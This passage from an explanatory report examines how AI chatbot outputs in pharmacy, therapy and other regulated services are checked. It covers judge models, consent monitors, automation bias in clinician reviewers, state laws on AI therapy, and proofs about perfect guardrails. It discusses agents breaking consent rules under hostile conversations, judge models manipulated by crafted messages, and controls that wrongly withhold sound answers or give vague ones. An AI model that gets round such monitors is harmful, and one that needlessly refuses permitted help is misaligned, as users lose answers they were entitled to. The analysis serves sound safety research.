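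Ordinary software can do part of this work without a judge model. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the model quotes its source for each claim, and software confirms that the quoted words appear there. A judge model then only has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim, but this is still difficult. Pitis and colleagues compared several judges on 3,000 claims from existing fact-checking collections, and the best was right about 82% of the time, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. These tests are also slower than pattern rules because they need at least one extra language model call per draft.

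A groundedness test checks the statements in a draft, so a draft that leaves out a warning can pass. *VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for signs of bowel cancer in clinical notes, addresses one kind of omission by searching the whole note for text suggesting that the patient has a symptom before reporting it absent. This works because the developers listed the symptoms in advance. A similar check for missing warnings would need a list of the warnings each answer requires.

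Structured knowledge can supply that list. The software extracts names from the draft, such as drugs and conditions, and looks them up in a table or database, as the biomedical knowledge-graph screen did for relations between drugs and diseases. The lookup takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Most of the effort goes into building the table and keeping it current, and the check usually fails because an entry is missing. The table in *MDIA* covers ibuprofen's class of painkillers for patients with bleeding in the gut, but that entry would not match someone on warfarin who has not bled. *MDIA* also wrongly rejects educational tasks because they mention drug names.

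### Following a conversation

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier. A shop may email a customer about special offers if the customer has agreed to it, and no examination of the email alone can establish that. Kahani and colleagues built their monitor, C-Trace, for rules of this kind. It turns each message, use of a tool, consent and deletion request into an entry in a log, and labels the entry with the personal data involved and the purpose. It then applies four formal rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law:

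- Consent must come before any use of data that depends on it.
- The agent may use data only for purposes that the service has declared.
- It may use only the data that the purpose requires.
- It may not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for its deletion.

The monitor lets an action through, removes the excess data or blocks the action. Suppose a shopper writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday." An agent may act on this claim and send a marketing email. C-Trace counts only consent recorded by the shop's own opt-in system, so it finds none and blocks the email.

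Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on a simulated shop, airline, medical records service and bank, with 400 hostile conversations for each. Without a monitor, the agents broke the consent rule in up to 100% of the attempts. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in single messages, let nearly all of those violations through. C-Trace blocked every violation and raised no false alarms on ordinary requests. It typically took about two millionths of a second per event.

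The perfect score assumes that the software labels every event correctly. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the data labels, up to 12% of violations of a given type got through. When they removed half, up to 60% did. The program that scored the attacks used the same log and policy as the monitor, so the result shows that the rules work as written, but not that they capture the law. A separate model that judged the conversations from the text of the GDPR alone agreed with the scoring on only 71% of the consent violations. The rules are exact, but the software must first find the relevant facts in ordinary language, and it can miss them.

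### The warfarin answer, check by check

Suppose the patient asks the pharmacy's chatbot, "What can I take for a sore back?" The chatbot drafts a reply saying that paracetamol or ibuprofen usually helps, and that it is best to take ibuprofen with food.

The router correctly labels this as a medicines question. A search for "back pain" returns the passages on pain relief from the two leaflets, but perhaps not the passage that warns people on blood thinners. If the system uses a form with a compulsory field for people who should avoid the medicine, the model could fill it with "people with stomach ulcers" and never mention blood thinners. The outcome then depends on whether the system has the patient's pharmacy record.

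| Check | With only the question and draft | With warfarin on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted wording | Adds "ask a pharmacist if you take other medicines" but leaves the ibuprofen advice | The same, unless someone has written a warning for this pair |
| General safety classifier | Passes the draft, which fits no category of harm | Probably passes it, because the categories are the same |
| Judge with the rule "no ibuprofen with warfarin" | Answers "not applicable" | Should flag the draft, but can miss it |
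| Groundedness test | Passes the draft, because the leaflets support every claim | Passes it, unless the documents include advice for warfarin patients |
| Table of drug pairs | Has no second drug to look up | Flags ibuprofen with warfarin |
| Conversation monitor | Flags the draft only if the patient mentioned warfarin earlier | Flags the draft if it has a rule for this pair |

If the software has the record, it finds the error using the table and requests a new draft. The new draft recommends paracetamol, and the software must run all the checks again because this draft could leave out the advice to take the lowest dose that works. The log keeps both drafts, the pair that caused the flag and the version of the table.

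Without the record, a rule about the conversation could help where more checks on the same draft would not. The pharmacy could forbid any answer that names ibuprofen until the patient has said what else they take. Software could enforce that much as C-Trace looks for consent before a marketing email. Every customer would face an extra question, and some would answer it wrongly, but the system would no longer assume that patients take nothing else just because they haven't mentioned it.

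An answer grounded in a drug leaflet can still be wrong for the patient reading it, because the leaflet doesn't account for that patient's circumstances. Sometimes a necessary fact is not in any record. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) describes patients caring for a surgical wound at home. Clinical guidance can be clear about the next step, but it cannot establish whether the patient has finished the previous one or picked up the right dressing.

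The documents may also be wrong. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), researchers gave models altered medical evidence, some of it dangerous to follow. The models rarely refused or expressed doubt, and gave confident, unsafe answers based on it. A groundedness test would pass such answers, because they agree with their sources.

### Errors that the model and the judge share

Using a second model as a judge is like getting a second opinion, but it is much less useful if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time and its judge misses 10% of them. Then one answer in 100 reaches the reader with an error. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model in half of those wrong answers, at least five in 100 reach the reader with an error.

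Models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. Choosing the best available judge for the best available model may therefore increase the overlap.

Using a judge from another company helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean a perfect match, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting differs from checking a draft, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and models built for making decisions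 also gave wrong scores in the same places when used as judges. Combining them brought only small gains.

Looking for disagreement between answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect. If two models both learned last year's income limit for a benefit, they will agree on it however many times someone asks.

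Judges can also learn errors from their training data. Pitis and colleagues used a language model to label training examples for their verifier, then had people review a sample. The reviewers confirmed nine wrong labels, and a verifier trained on that model's labels repeated all nine mistakes. Training another verifier on labels chosen jointly by models from different families reduced the problem in this small sample, and that verifier agreed with the human majority on seven of the nine.

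A check that draws on different information from the model is more likely to make different mistakes. OpenAI's tutorial warns that a message crafted to manipulate the main model may also manipulate a judge model, and recommends adding rules or older kinds of software that do not share this weakness. A table of drug pairs will have gaps, but not necessarily the same ones as the model's knowledge, and a pharmacist can read the table and fill its gaps.

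## The view that a qualified person should answer for every output

A pharmacist who can correct a table of drug pairs can also check a chatbot's answer before the patient sees it. Professional bodies and courts tend to favour this kind of control. Regulators license people to exercise judgement, and on this view those people cannot delegate it to a program. A client can sue a named professional and a regulator can take away their licence, but a program has no money or licence to lose. Judges have reasoned similarly when sanctioning lawyers who signed filings with invented citations.

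A professional may also know the client. A pharmacist who fills a patient's warfarin prescription every month may remember the drug when the patient asks about a sore back without mentioning it.

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued guidance that makes physicians responsible for how they use AI. Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, feared the guidance and a new federal rule on discrimination would leave doctors liable. He said the federal position was that if an algorithm discriminates against a patient, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now".

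### What answering for a text involves

Under the strictest arrangement, a professional reads every draft before release, as tutors did in a trial of supervised AI tutoring in British schools. A busy service would need many staff to do this. PC Chat received 100,000 questions in its first week. At 30 seconds each, reading the replies would take 833 hours, a week's work for about 21 full-time pharmacists, and every patient would have to wait for a pharmacist to read the reply.

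Reading a random sample takes far less work than reading every output. The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators to prepare for medical AI that works without constant supervision by overextended clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Experts would spot-check products once they were on the market. The AMA also wants regular audits of AI tools used for clinical review, including after significant changes to a model, Physicians Practice (2026) reports.

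Sampling measures how good a service is, but it doesn't protect a patient whose answer nobody read. It also takes more reading than people might expect. If a pharmacist reads 60 of 10,000 answers and finds no faults, up to about 5% of the answers, or nearly 500, could still be defective at the usual 95% confidence level. If the pharmacist notices only 30% of the faults in those answers, the limit rises to about 16%.

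Someone can also be formally responsible for an output without reading it. A law could make the chief pharmacist liable for whatever the chatbot writes. Liability would give the pharmacist a strong reason to pay for good checks and give an injured patient someone to sue, but it would not catch errors by itself.

In practice, reviewing a text can become little more than signing it. *AI in clinical documentation* (Castro, 2026) describes a hospital doctor who reviews a polished progress note drafted by an AI assistant, agrees with most of it and clicks "sign". Nobody who sees the signature later can tell how closely the doctor read the note.

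### Do reviewers catch errors?

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians (65–75%) failed to deal adequately with the errors. They sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the participants thought the drafts were safe.

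With 20 physicians and four errors, the miss rate is only a rough estimate. The messages were also simulated, and a doctor may read more carefully when the patient is real, or less carefully at the end of a long clinic.

Doctors also make mistakes when they consult AI on a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. One group received sound suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

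Neither group worked unaided, so some of that gap may reflect how much good advice helped the first group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline.

Doctors might resist bad advice better if they reached their own view first and could inspect the AI's sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions together. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

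The citations had a large effect on which answers the doctors changed:

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting the citations was usually sensible. When most of the doctors rating a question found at least one supporting citation, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But when the AI was wrong and a source seemed to agree with it, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, the citations may not be the whole cause.

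If the pattern holds elsewhere, it weakens the case for combining a groundedness test with a human reader, because both tend to accept an answer that agrees with its sources. If a leaflet recommends ibuprofen for back pain, for example, both could wrongly accept that advice for the patient on warfarin.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential explanation by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute it to how people divide limited attention. Someone who has other work to do and has watched a system give good answers all morning checks the next answer less closely.

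An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the same review, shows how strong the effect can be. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so a hospital could not rely on experience to catch most of the errors.

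Better models may make the reviewer's job harder. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to overlook the remaining errors. More than a fifth of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment contained an error. If only one draft in 100 did, and a reviewer still noticed 30% of the faulty ones, the reviewer would read about 333 drafts for every error caught, which would take nearly three hours at 30 seconds each. After a few weeks, most people would probably read faster and notice a smaller share of the errors.

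A better model would still result in fewer errors reaching patients. But an institution that assumes the reviewer will catch a fixed share of errors will overestimate its protection.

Omissions are especially easy to miss because the text contains nothing false. A reviewer who reads that paracetamol or ibuprofen usually helps with back pain has to notice that a question about other medicines is missing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

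There is no simple remedy. The course on AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan, and explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An institution could at least measure the problem by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

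### What review costs

Careful review takes time, which reduces the benefit of having a model write the draft. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) measured this in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* using HAIMEDA, a system that drafts damage assessments for medical devices. Insurers and courts use these assessments, and a person must sign off each one before anyone relies on it. HAIMEDA compares each draft with the case data and shows the expert any unsupported claims or missing details.

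One expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. Writing time fell by 50% and document research by 33%, but final review took twice as long. Total productive time fell by 30%, excluding work the system could not affect, such as inspecting the device.

Six reports are too few to estimate the time saving reliably. If the assisted reports took seven hours each and the others took seven, seven and sixteen, the assisted average would be 30% lower because of one difficult case. Sigloch and Benzmüller chose cases of similar scope to limit this problem, but even if all three assisted reports were quicker than all three others, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The expert also helped to develop the system, and other experts may work differently.

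The direction of the changes is plausible, since people usually need longer to check a text they did not write. The total saving depends on how much of the job was already review. HAIMEDA's percentages imply that, without the system, review took at most about 13% of the expert's time. In a job that was 40% writing, 20% research and 40% review, the same changes would increase the total time by 13%.

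Sigloch and Benzmüller did not assess automation bias, so the longer review does not show that the expert found more errors. In their separate tests, the software failed to detect 28% of invented statements and 35% of omitted ones, so the expert still has many errors to find.

Review can also take up time in ordinary medical correspondence. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of a patient portal, which found that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can leave physicians with more editing. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts available to them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had extra text to read.

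### Software that checks the professional

The roles can also be reversed, with the professional making the decision and the software checking for mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Their tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to read the clinician's notes at several points during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one, and the clinician decides how to respond.

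The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so for every 100 diagnostic errors made without the tool, clinicians would still make about 84 with it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in whether patients felt better afterwards. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result, but the study took place during real visits, unlike most of the evidence on reviewers.

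This arrangement suits the way people pay attention, because software can examine the thousandth note as closely as the first, and the clinician has thought about the patient before any warning appears. It still depends on clinicians heeding the warnings, and Korom and colleagues say the results required an active effort to get staff to use the tool. It also gives up much of the time that automatic drafting saves, because the clinician does the work first.

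The order of work may matter less for diagnosis. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone.

### Who is responsible for a faulty draft

It seems unfair to make reviewers solely responsible for a draft if they miss most of its errors. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers made a version of this argument to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, which had asked for comments on a discussion paper. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, because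 the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

The AMA has argued that liability for AI errors should be divided appropriately and limited for physicians. It says worry about liability makes doctors hesitant to adopt the technology. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a "no-win" position in which doctors answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand.

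One practical reason to place more of the responsibility on developers is that correcting a fault in the product, such as a missing warning, protects everyone who uses it, while a doctor who notices the fault protects only one patient. But the developer has never met the patient, and a doctor with no liability would have less reason to read the draft. Dividing the responsibility would deal with both problems, although a court would still have to decide whether an error came from a defect in the product or involved a fact the doctor should have known.

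Developers and their representatives have responded mainly by commenting on regulation. When the FDA consulted earlier on monitoring AI devices after sale, medical groups said that reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules, Healthcare Dive reports. In the October 2026 round, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce commented on behalf of members that include device makers, AI model developers and healthcare systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the FDA to consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" when judging how serious a wrong output could be.

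The Chamber's request concerns how the FDA rates risk, not who pays damages. But it would count the reviewer as a reason to consider a product safe, and a lower risk rating could let the developer supply less evidence. In that case, the rating should depend on how many errors such reviewers catch. If a product's drafts resembled those in Biro and colleagues' experiment, having a physician read them should lower its risk rating very little.

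## The views that some outputs should be barred, or that controls should be few

A legislature that trusts neither checking software nor hurried reviewers can ban chatbots from giving certain advice. Others conclude from the same evidence that there should be fewer controls, because a blocked answer can also hurt the person who asked for it.

### Advice that only a licensed person may give

The case for barring some AI outputs starts with professional licensing. States allow only qualified people to treat patients or represent clients, and can punish those who do the work badly. Steve Padilla, a California state senator who wrote a bill on AI therapy, says AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself" (Office of Senator Padilla).

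A bar also works without anyone having to recognise a bad answer, which is an advantage because no check is guaranteed to catch them all. This matters most where a single bad answer could lead to a death. Someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to judge a chatbot's reply, and often nobody else sees it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of Padilla's bill, says that companion chatbots offering supposed therapeutic advice have in some cases led to "tragic outcomes".

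Illinois banned therapy conducted by AI in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes if they take full responsibility for the results. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved, or "detect emotions or mental states". The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

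An app that sells AI therapy sessions clearly breaks this law, but it is less clear whether a general chatbot does when it comforts someone after a divorce. The Act counts services provided to "improve" a person's mental health as therapy, but exempts public self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy.

The ban on detecting emotions could also rule out a useful safeguard, because read literally it would stop a therapist from using software that scans clients' messages for signs of suicidal distress. Yet companion chatbot laws in eleven states require a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to Moen (2026) in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*.

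*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont, Tennessee, Colorado and Maine. The wording that Moen quotes shows that "ban" covers quite different laws. Rhode Island copied the Illinois model almost word for word in June 2026. Nevada forbids a provider to imply that its system is a therapist or doctor, or to offer a system "specifically programmed" for work that would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. Tennessee bars only advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Moen works for an app maker with a stake in these rules, but the page links each law to the official text.

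The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), the state's main law on the subject, prohibits any "term, letter, or phrase" in an AI system's advertising or functionality that implies that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The law does not regulate the advice itself. A pharmacy chatbot that signs its messages "Dr Lee" would break the law even if its advice was perfect, but one that recommends ibuprofen to a warfarin patient under its own name would not. Software could search drafts for "MD" or "registered nurse", but no list would include every phrase that implies a licence, such as "in my twenty years of practice".

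More states are passing laws against false claims of this kind. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists misrepresentation of licensed services as a common concern of the 12 laws, nine of which take effect in 2027.

California came close to adopting a ban like the one in Illinois. Padilla's bill would have prohibited anyone from offering therapy through a companion chatbot. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. It passed its final votes 74–1 and 40–0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*.

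On the same day, Newsom signed a law that bars health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed person (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). The law exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders or help finding information that patients ask for. A clinic whose chatbot answers the question about back pain would have to decide whether the chatbot is finding information or exercising judgement. Finance has the same difficulty, because the law there separates guidance from advice.

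New York's legislature has considered making companies liable for what their chatbots write. According to the law firm Dechert, the original bill covered "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws reserve for qualified people, and let users sue for damages. Even a correct answer would have been unlawful if giving it counted as practising a profession. Yolin (2026) notes in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that the bill exempted developers who only license their technology to others, so a pharmacy would have been liable for its chatbot, but not the company that licensed it the model.

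In May 2026 senators narrowed the bill. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), bars operators from knowingly letting a chatbot "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" in a way that would be unlawful for a person. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is no defence, but an operator is not liable if a user deliberately gets round its safeguards. The amendment removed the right to sue and would instead let the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day. The bill has been pending in the Senate Rules Committee since June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*.

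New York has enacted a ban that depends on the user's age. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that from January 1, 2027 companion chatbots may not use a dozen kinds of "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. School districts that ban pupils from using generative AI also base the restriction on who the user is.

Some supporters of these laws have a financial interest in them. The Illinois Act is partly meant to protect the jobs of behavioural health providers, Southern Illinois Now reports. The California Medical Association and the union SEIU California backed the law on implied licences, according to Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*, and a New York State Bar Association committee backed the New York bill. Professionals also see the harm that unqualified advice does, so their financial interest doesn't make them wrong.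 But when a rule protects professionals' fees as well as patients, its effect on people who can't get an appointment deserves a close look.

### The case for fewer controls

Nearly one-third of Californians live in areas short of mental health providers, according to Padilla's own office. A law that reserves therapy for licensed people does not increase the number of providers. The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill attributes the use of AI for mental health partly to an overburdened care system. Its analysis of the law on healthcare providers, *AB 1979* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), lists wider access in remote and underserved areas among the benefits of generative AI.

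People who favour few controls compare a chatbot with whatever the user would otherwise have, which may be a search engine, a relative or nothing. By that standard, an answer that a pharmacist would find fault with can still be an improvement. They also point out that barring specialised services may send people to general chatbots not designed for the purpose.

Controls short of a ban can also withhold many sound answers, as the keyword filter at the simulated bank, Llama Guard 2 and the retrieval system in Zanzibar all did. Most of these controls suited their task badly, and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged far fewer safe prescriptions after further training. The examples are therefore better evidence against careless controls than against having many controls.

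A system can also comply with a cautious rule by giving a vaguer answer. The patient who asked how much alcohol is safe with warfarin got an accurate reply that didn't give a limit. "Speak to your doctor" is good advice only for people who have a doctor and can wait three months for an appointment. Vague answers are harder to find in a log than refusals because they look like successful replies.

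Penalties make this worse because they apply to only one kind of mistake. An operator that faces a penalty of $15,000 a day for a forbidden answer pays nothing for withholding a helpful one, so its lawyers will tell it to withhold some lawful answers too. It will withhold more if the law is unclear about which answers are forbidden. *Bloomberg Government's New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws (2026)*, an opinion piece, objected that the original New York bill left courts to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorised practice begins. The amended bill largely meets that objection.

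Newsom made a related argument in October 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Newsday quotes his warning that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban". No company can guarantee that a language model will never write such things, so a law that requires a guarantee may in effect ban the product.

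The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the industry's case in its October 2026 comments to the FDA. It says a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It asks the FDA to count the harm of sending people to care they don't need as well as the harm of failing to send those who do need it. It also objects to treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it directly, since one that gathers information for the next appointment is much less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose today. Finally, it warns that sharp cutoffs between risk categories would encourage manufacturers to design products around the cutoffs instead of the risks.

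These are reasonable points, and they come from an organisation whose members would profit if the FDA accepted them. Device makers and model developers want to sell more products with less testing. The Chamber also represents employers who pay for their workers' health coverage and would save money if software replaced some appointments. Patients without a doctor may want the same thing, but the Chamber does not represent them.

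High demand for a chatbot is weak evidence that people have no other source of advice. Some of PC Chat's customers could have asked at the pharmacy counter instead. For them, the chatbot replaced a better adviser, which is what supporters of barring some outputs fear.

A chatbot also has no obvious way to qualify for an exemption from a ban. An unlicensed person can study and take an exam, but the Illinois Act contains no test that a good enough system could pass. The FDA has raised the idea of judging generative AI devices by their competence, but Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

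### What people would rely on instead

Two people who agree on how often a chatbot is wrong can still disagree about banning it, because they have different expectations of what its users will do after reading its answers.

Suppose 10,000 people who take warfarin ask a chatbot what to take for a sore back, and 4% of them take ibuprofen as a result of its reply. If the law barred the chatbot from answering, 40% would ask a pharmacist, and 1% of those would still take ibuprofen. The other 60% would decide for themselves, and 20% of them would take it. In total, 1,240 people would take ibuprofen under the bar (40 + 1,200), compared with 400 if the chatbot answered.

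The result reverses if any one of these assumptions changes enough:

| Assumption changed | Take ibuprofen if the chatbot answers | Take ibuprofen if the law bars it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,240 |
| 90% would ask a pharmacist | 400 | 290 |
| Only 5% of those deciding alone would take ibuprofen | 400 | 340 |
| The chatbot leads 15% to take ibuprofen | 1,500 | 1,240 |

Barring the chatbot's reply would be as safe as allowing it if about 84% of people asked a pharmacist, if 6% of those deciding alone took ibuprofen, or if 12.4% of people took it after the chatbot's reply. Smaller changes are enough if they happen together. If 60% asked a pharmacist, 10% of the rest took ibuprofen, and the chatbot led 5% to take it, the bar would be slightly safer, with 460 people taking ibuprofen instead of 500.

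The example treats every case of taking ibuprofen as equally harmful. Someone who takes it on a chatbot's recommendation may keep taking it for longer because they believe it is safe. Under the original assumptions, the bar would be the better choice if each of these cases did more than 3.1 times as much harm as each of the others. The example also ignores people who would take nothing and stay in pain, which counts against the bar.

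The same method can test an output check. The check in the earlier pharmacy example catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly stops 10% of sound ones, so it misses 80 bad answers and stops 1,280 answers in all. If people whose answers it stops behave as they would under a bar, about 159 of them take ibuprofen anyway. That brings the total taking ibuprofen to 239, compared with 400 without a check. But if the check wrongly stopped more than about 24% of sound answers, it would do more harm than good. With Llama Guard 2's original error rates on prescriptions, about 1,012 people would take ibuprofen, so having no check would be much safer.

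For therapy, the missing numbers are harder to guess. Without a chatbot, its users might call a crisis line, talk to a friend or tell nobody. Some might also stop looking for a therapist because the chatbot seems to be enough.

Researchers could collect most of these numbers. They could contact people soon after a chatbot declined to answer and ask what they did next. Professionals could then judge those decisions alongside the chatbot's answers, without knowing which were which. For low-risk questions, a service could randomly assign users to a stricter or looser check and compare how the two groups fared. The follow-up would have to include people who got no answer, although they are the most likely to have left the service.

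The state laws also allow a natural comparison because Nevada's took effect in July 2025, Illinois's in August 2025 and Rhode Island's in June 2026. Researchers could compare crisis calls, emergency visits and therapy appointments before and after each date with those in similar states. They would also need to measure chatbot use, since people in Illinois can still open a general chatbot and describe their problems. If use barely changed, researchers would learn little from the comparison about whether barring the advice helps or harms people.

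## What an automated check can guarantee

Whether a service should check an answer or refuse to give one depends on how accurate the check can be. Ideally, an institution could promise that its software blocks every text that breaks a rule and releases every text that doesn't. Amer, Kinczel and Long worked out in November 2026 which rules allow that promise. For other rules, it can at best promise a low error rate.

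### Rules that software can enforce exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* defines a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. A policy is decidable if some procedure can take any text and determine correctly, in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it. The paper proves that for a model that could write any possible text, given the right question and the right random choices, a perfect check exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

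If a procedure can decide whether the policy forbids any given text, a perfect check can run that procedure. Conversely, a computer can use a perfect check to decide whether the policy forbids a given text. The check may need the user's question as well as the answer, so the computer first tries combinations of a question and the model's random choices, one after another, until the model writes that text. This search always ends because the model can write any text. The computer then runs the check on the question and the text to learn whether the policy forbids the text. This works for every text, so if no procedure can decide the policy, no perfect check exists.

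An automated check for an undecidable policy must misjudge infinitely many texts. If it misjudged only 500, someone could add a list of those 500 with the right verdicts and make the check perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. If the check never releases a forbidden text, all of its mistakes are permitted texts that it blocks.

A rule might require a letter to investors to include the sentence "The value of investments can fall as well as rise." Software can always tell whether the sentence is there by reading the letter once, so the rule is decidable, as is a ban on any list of phrases. Amer, Kinczel and Long show that a rule allowing only true statements is undecidable, even for statements about whole numbers. Their proof uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no program can list every true statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A perfect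 check for truth would make such a list possible.

Letters to investors don't contain the kind of statement that no program can check, and narrower rules about truth can be decidable. For example, a program can decide whether a statement that involves only addition is true, or whether every figure in a certain box matches a certain table. But making a rule exact can also change what it protects. If the rule only requires a certain sentence, a letter could promise large gains for three pages, include that sentence on the last line and pass.

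### What the theorem leaves open

Real chatbots stop at a length limit, so they can't write every possible text and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. When the number of possible texts is finite, a perfect check exists in principle, because someone could list all the forbidden ones, though the list could be impossibly long. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>500</sup> possible replies of 100 tokens. A particular system may have a perfect check that needs much less computation, but no general method can produce the right check from the length limit alone. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that in some settings no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if it runs longer than the model.

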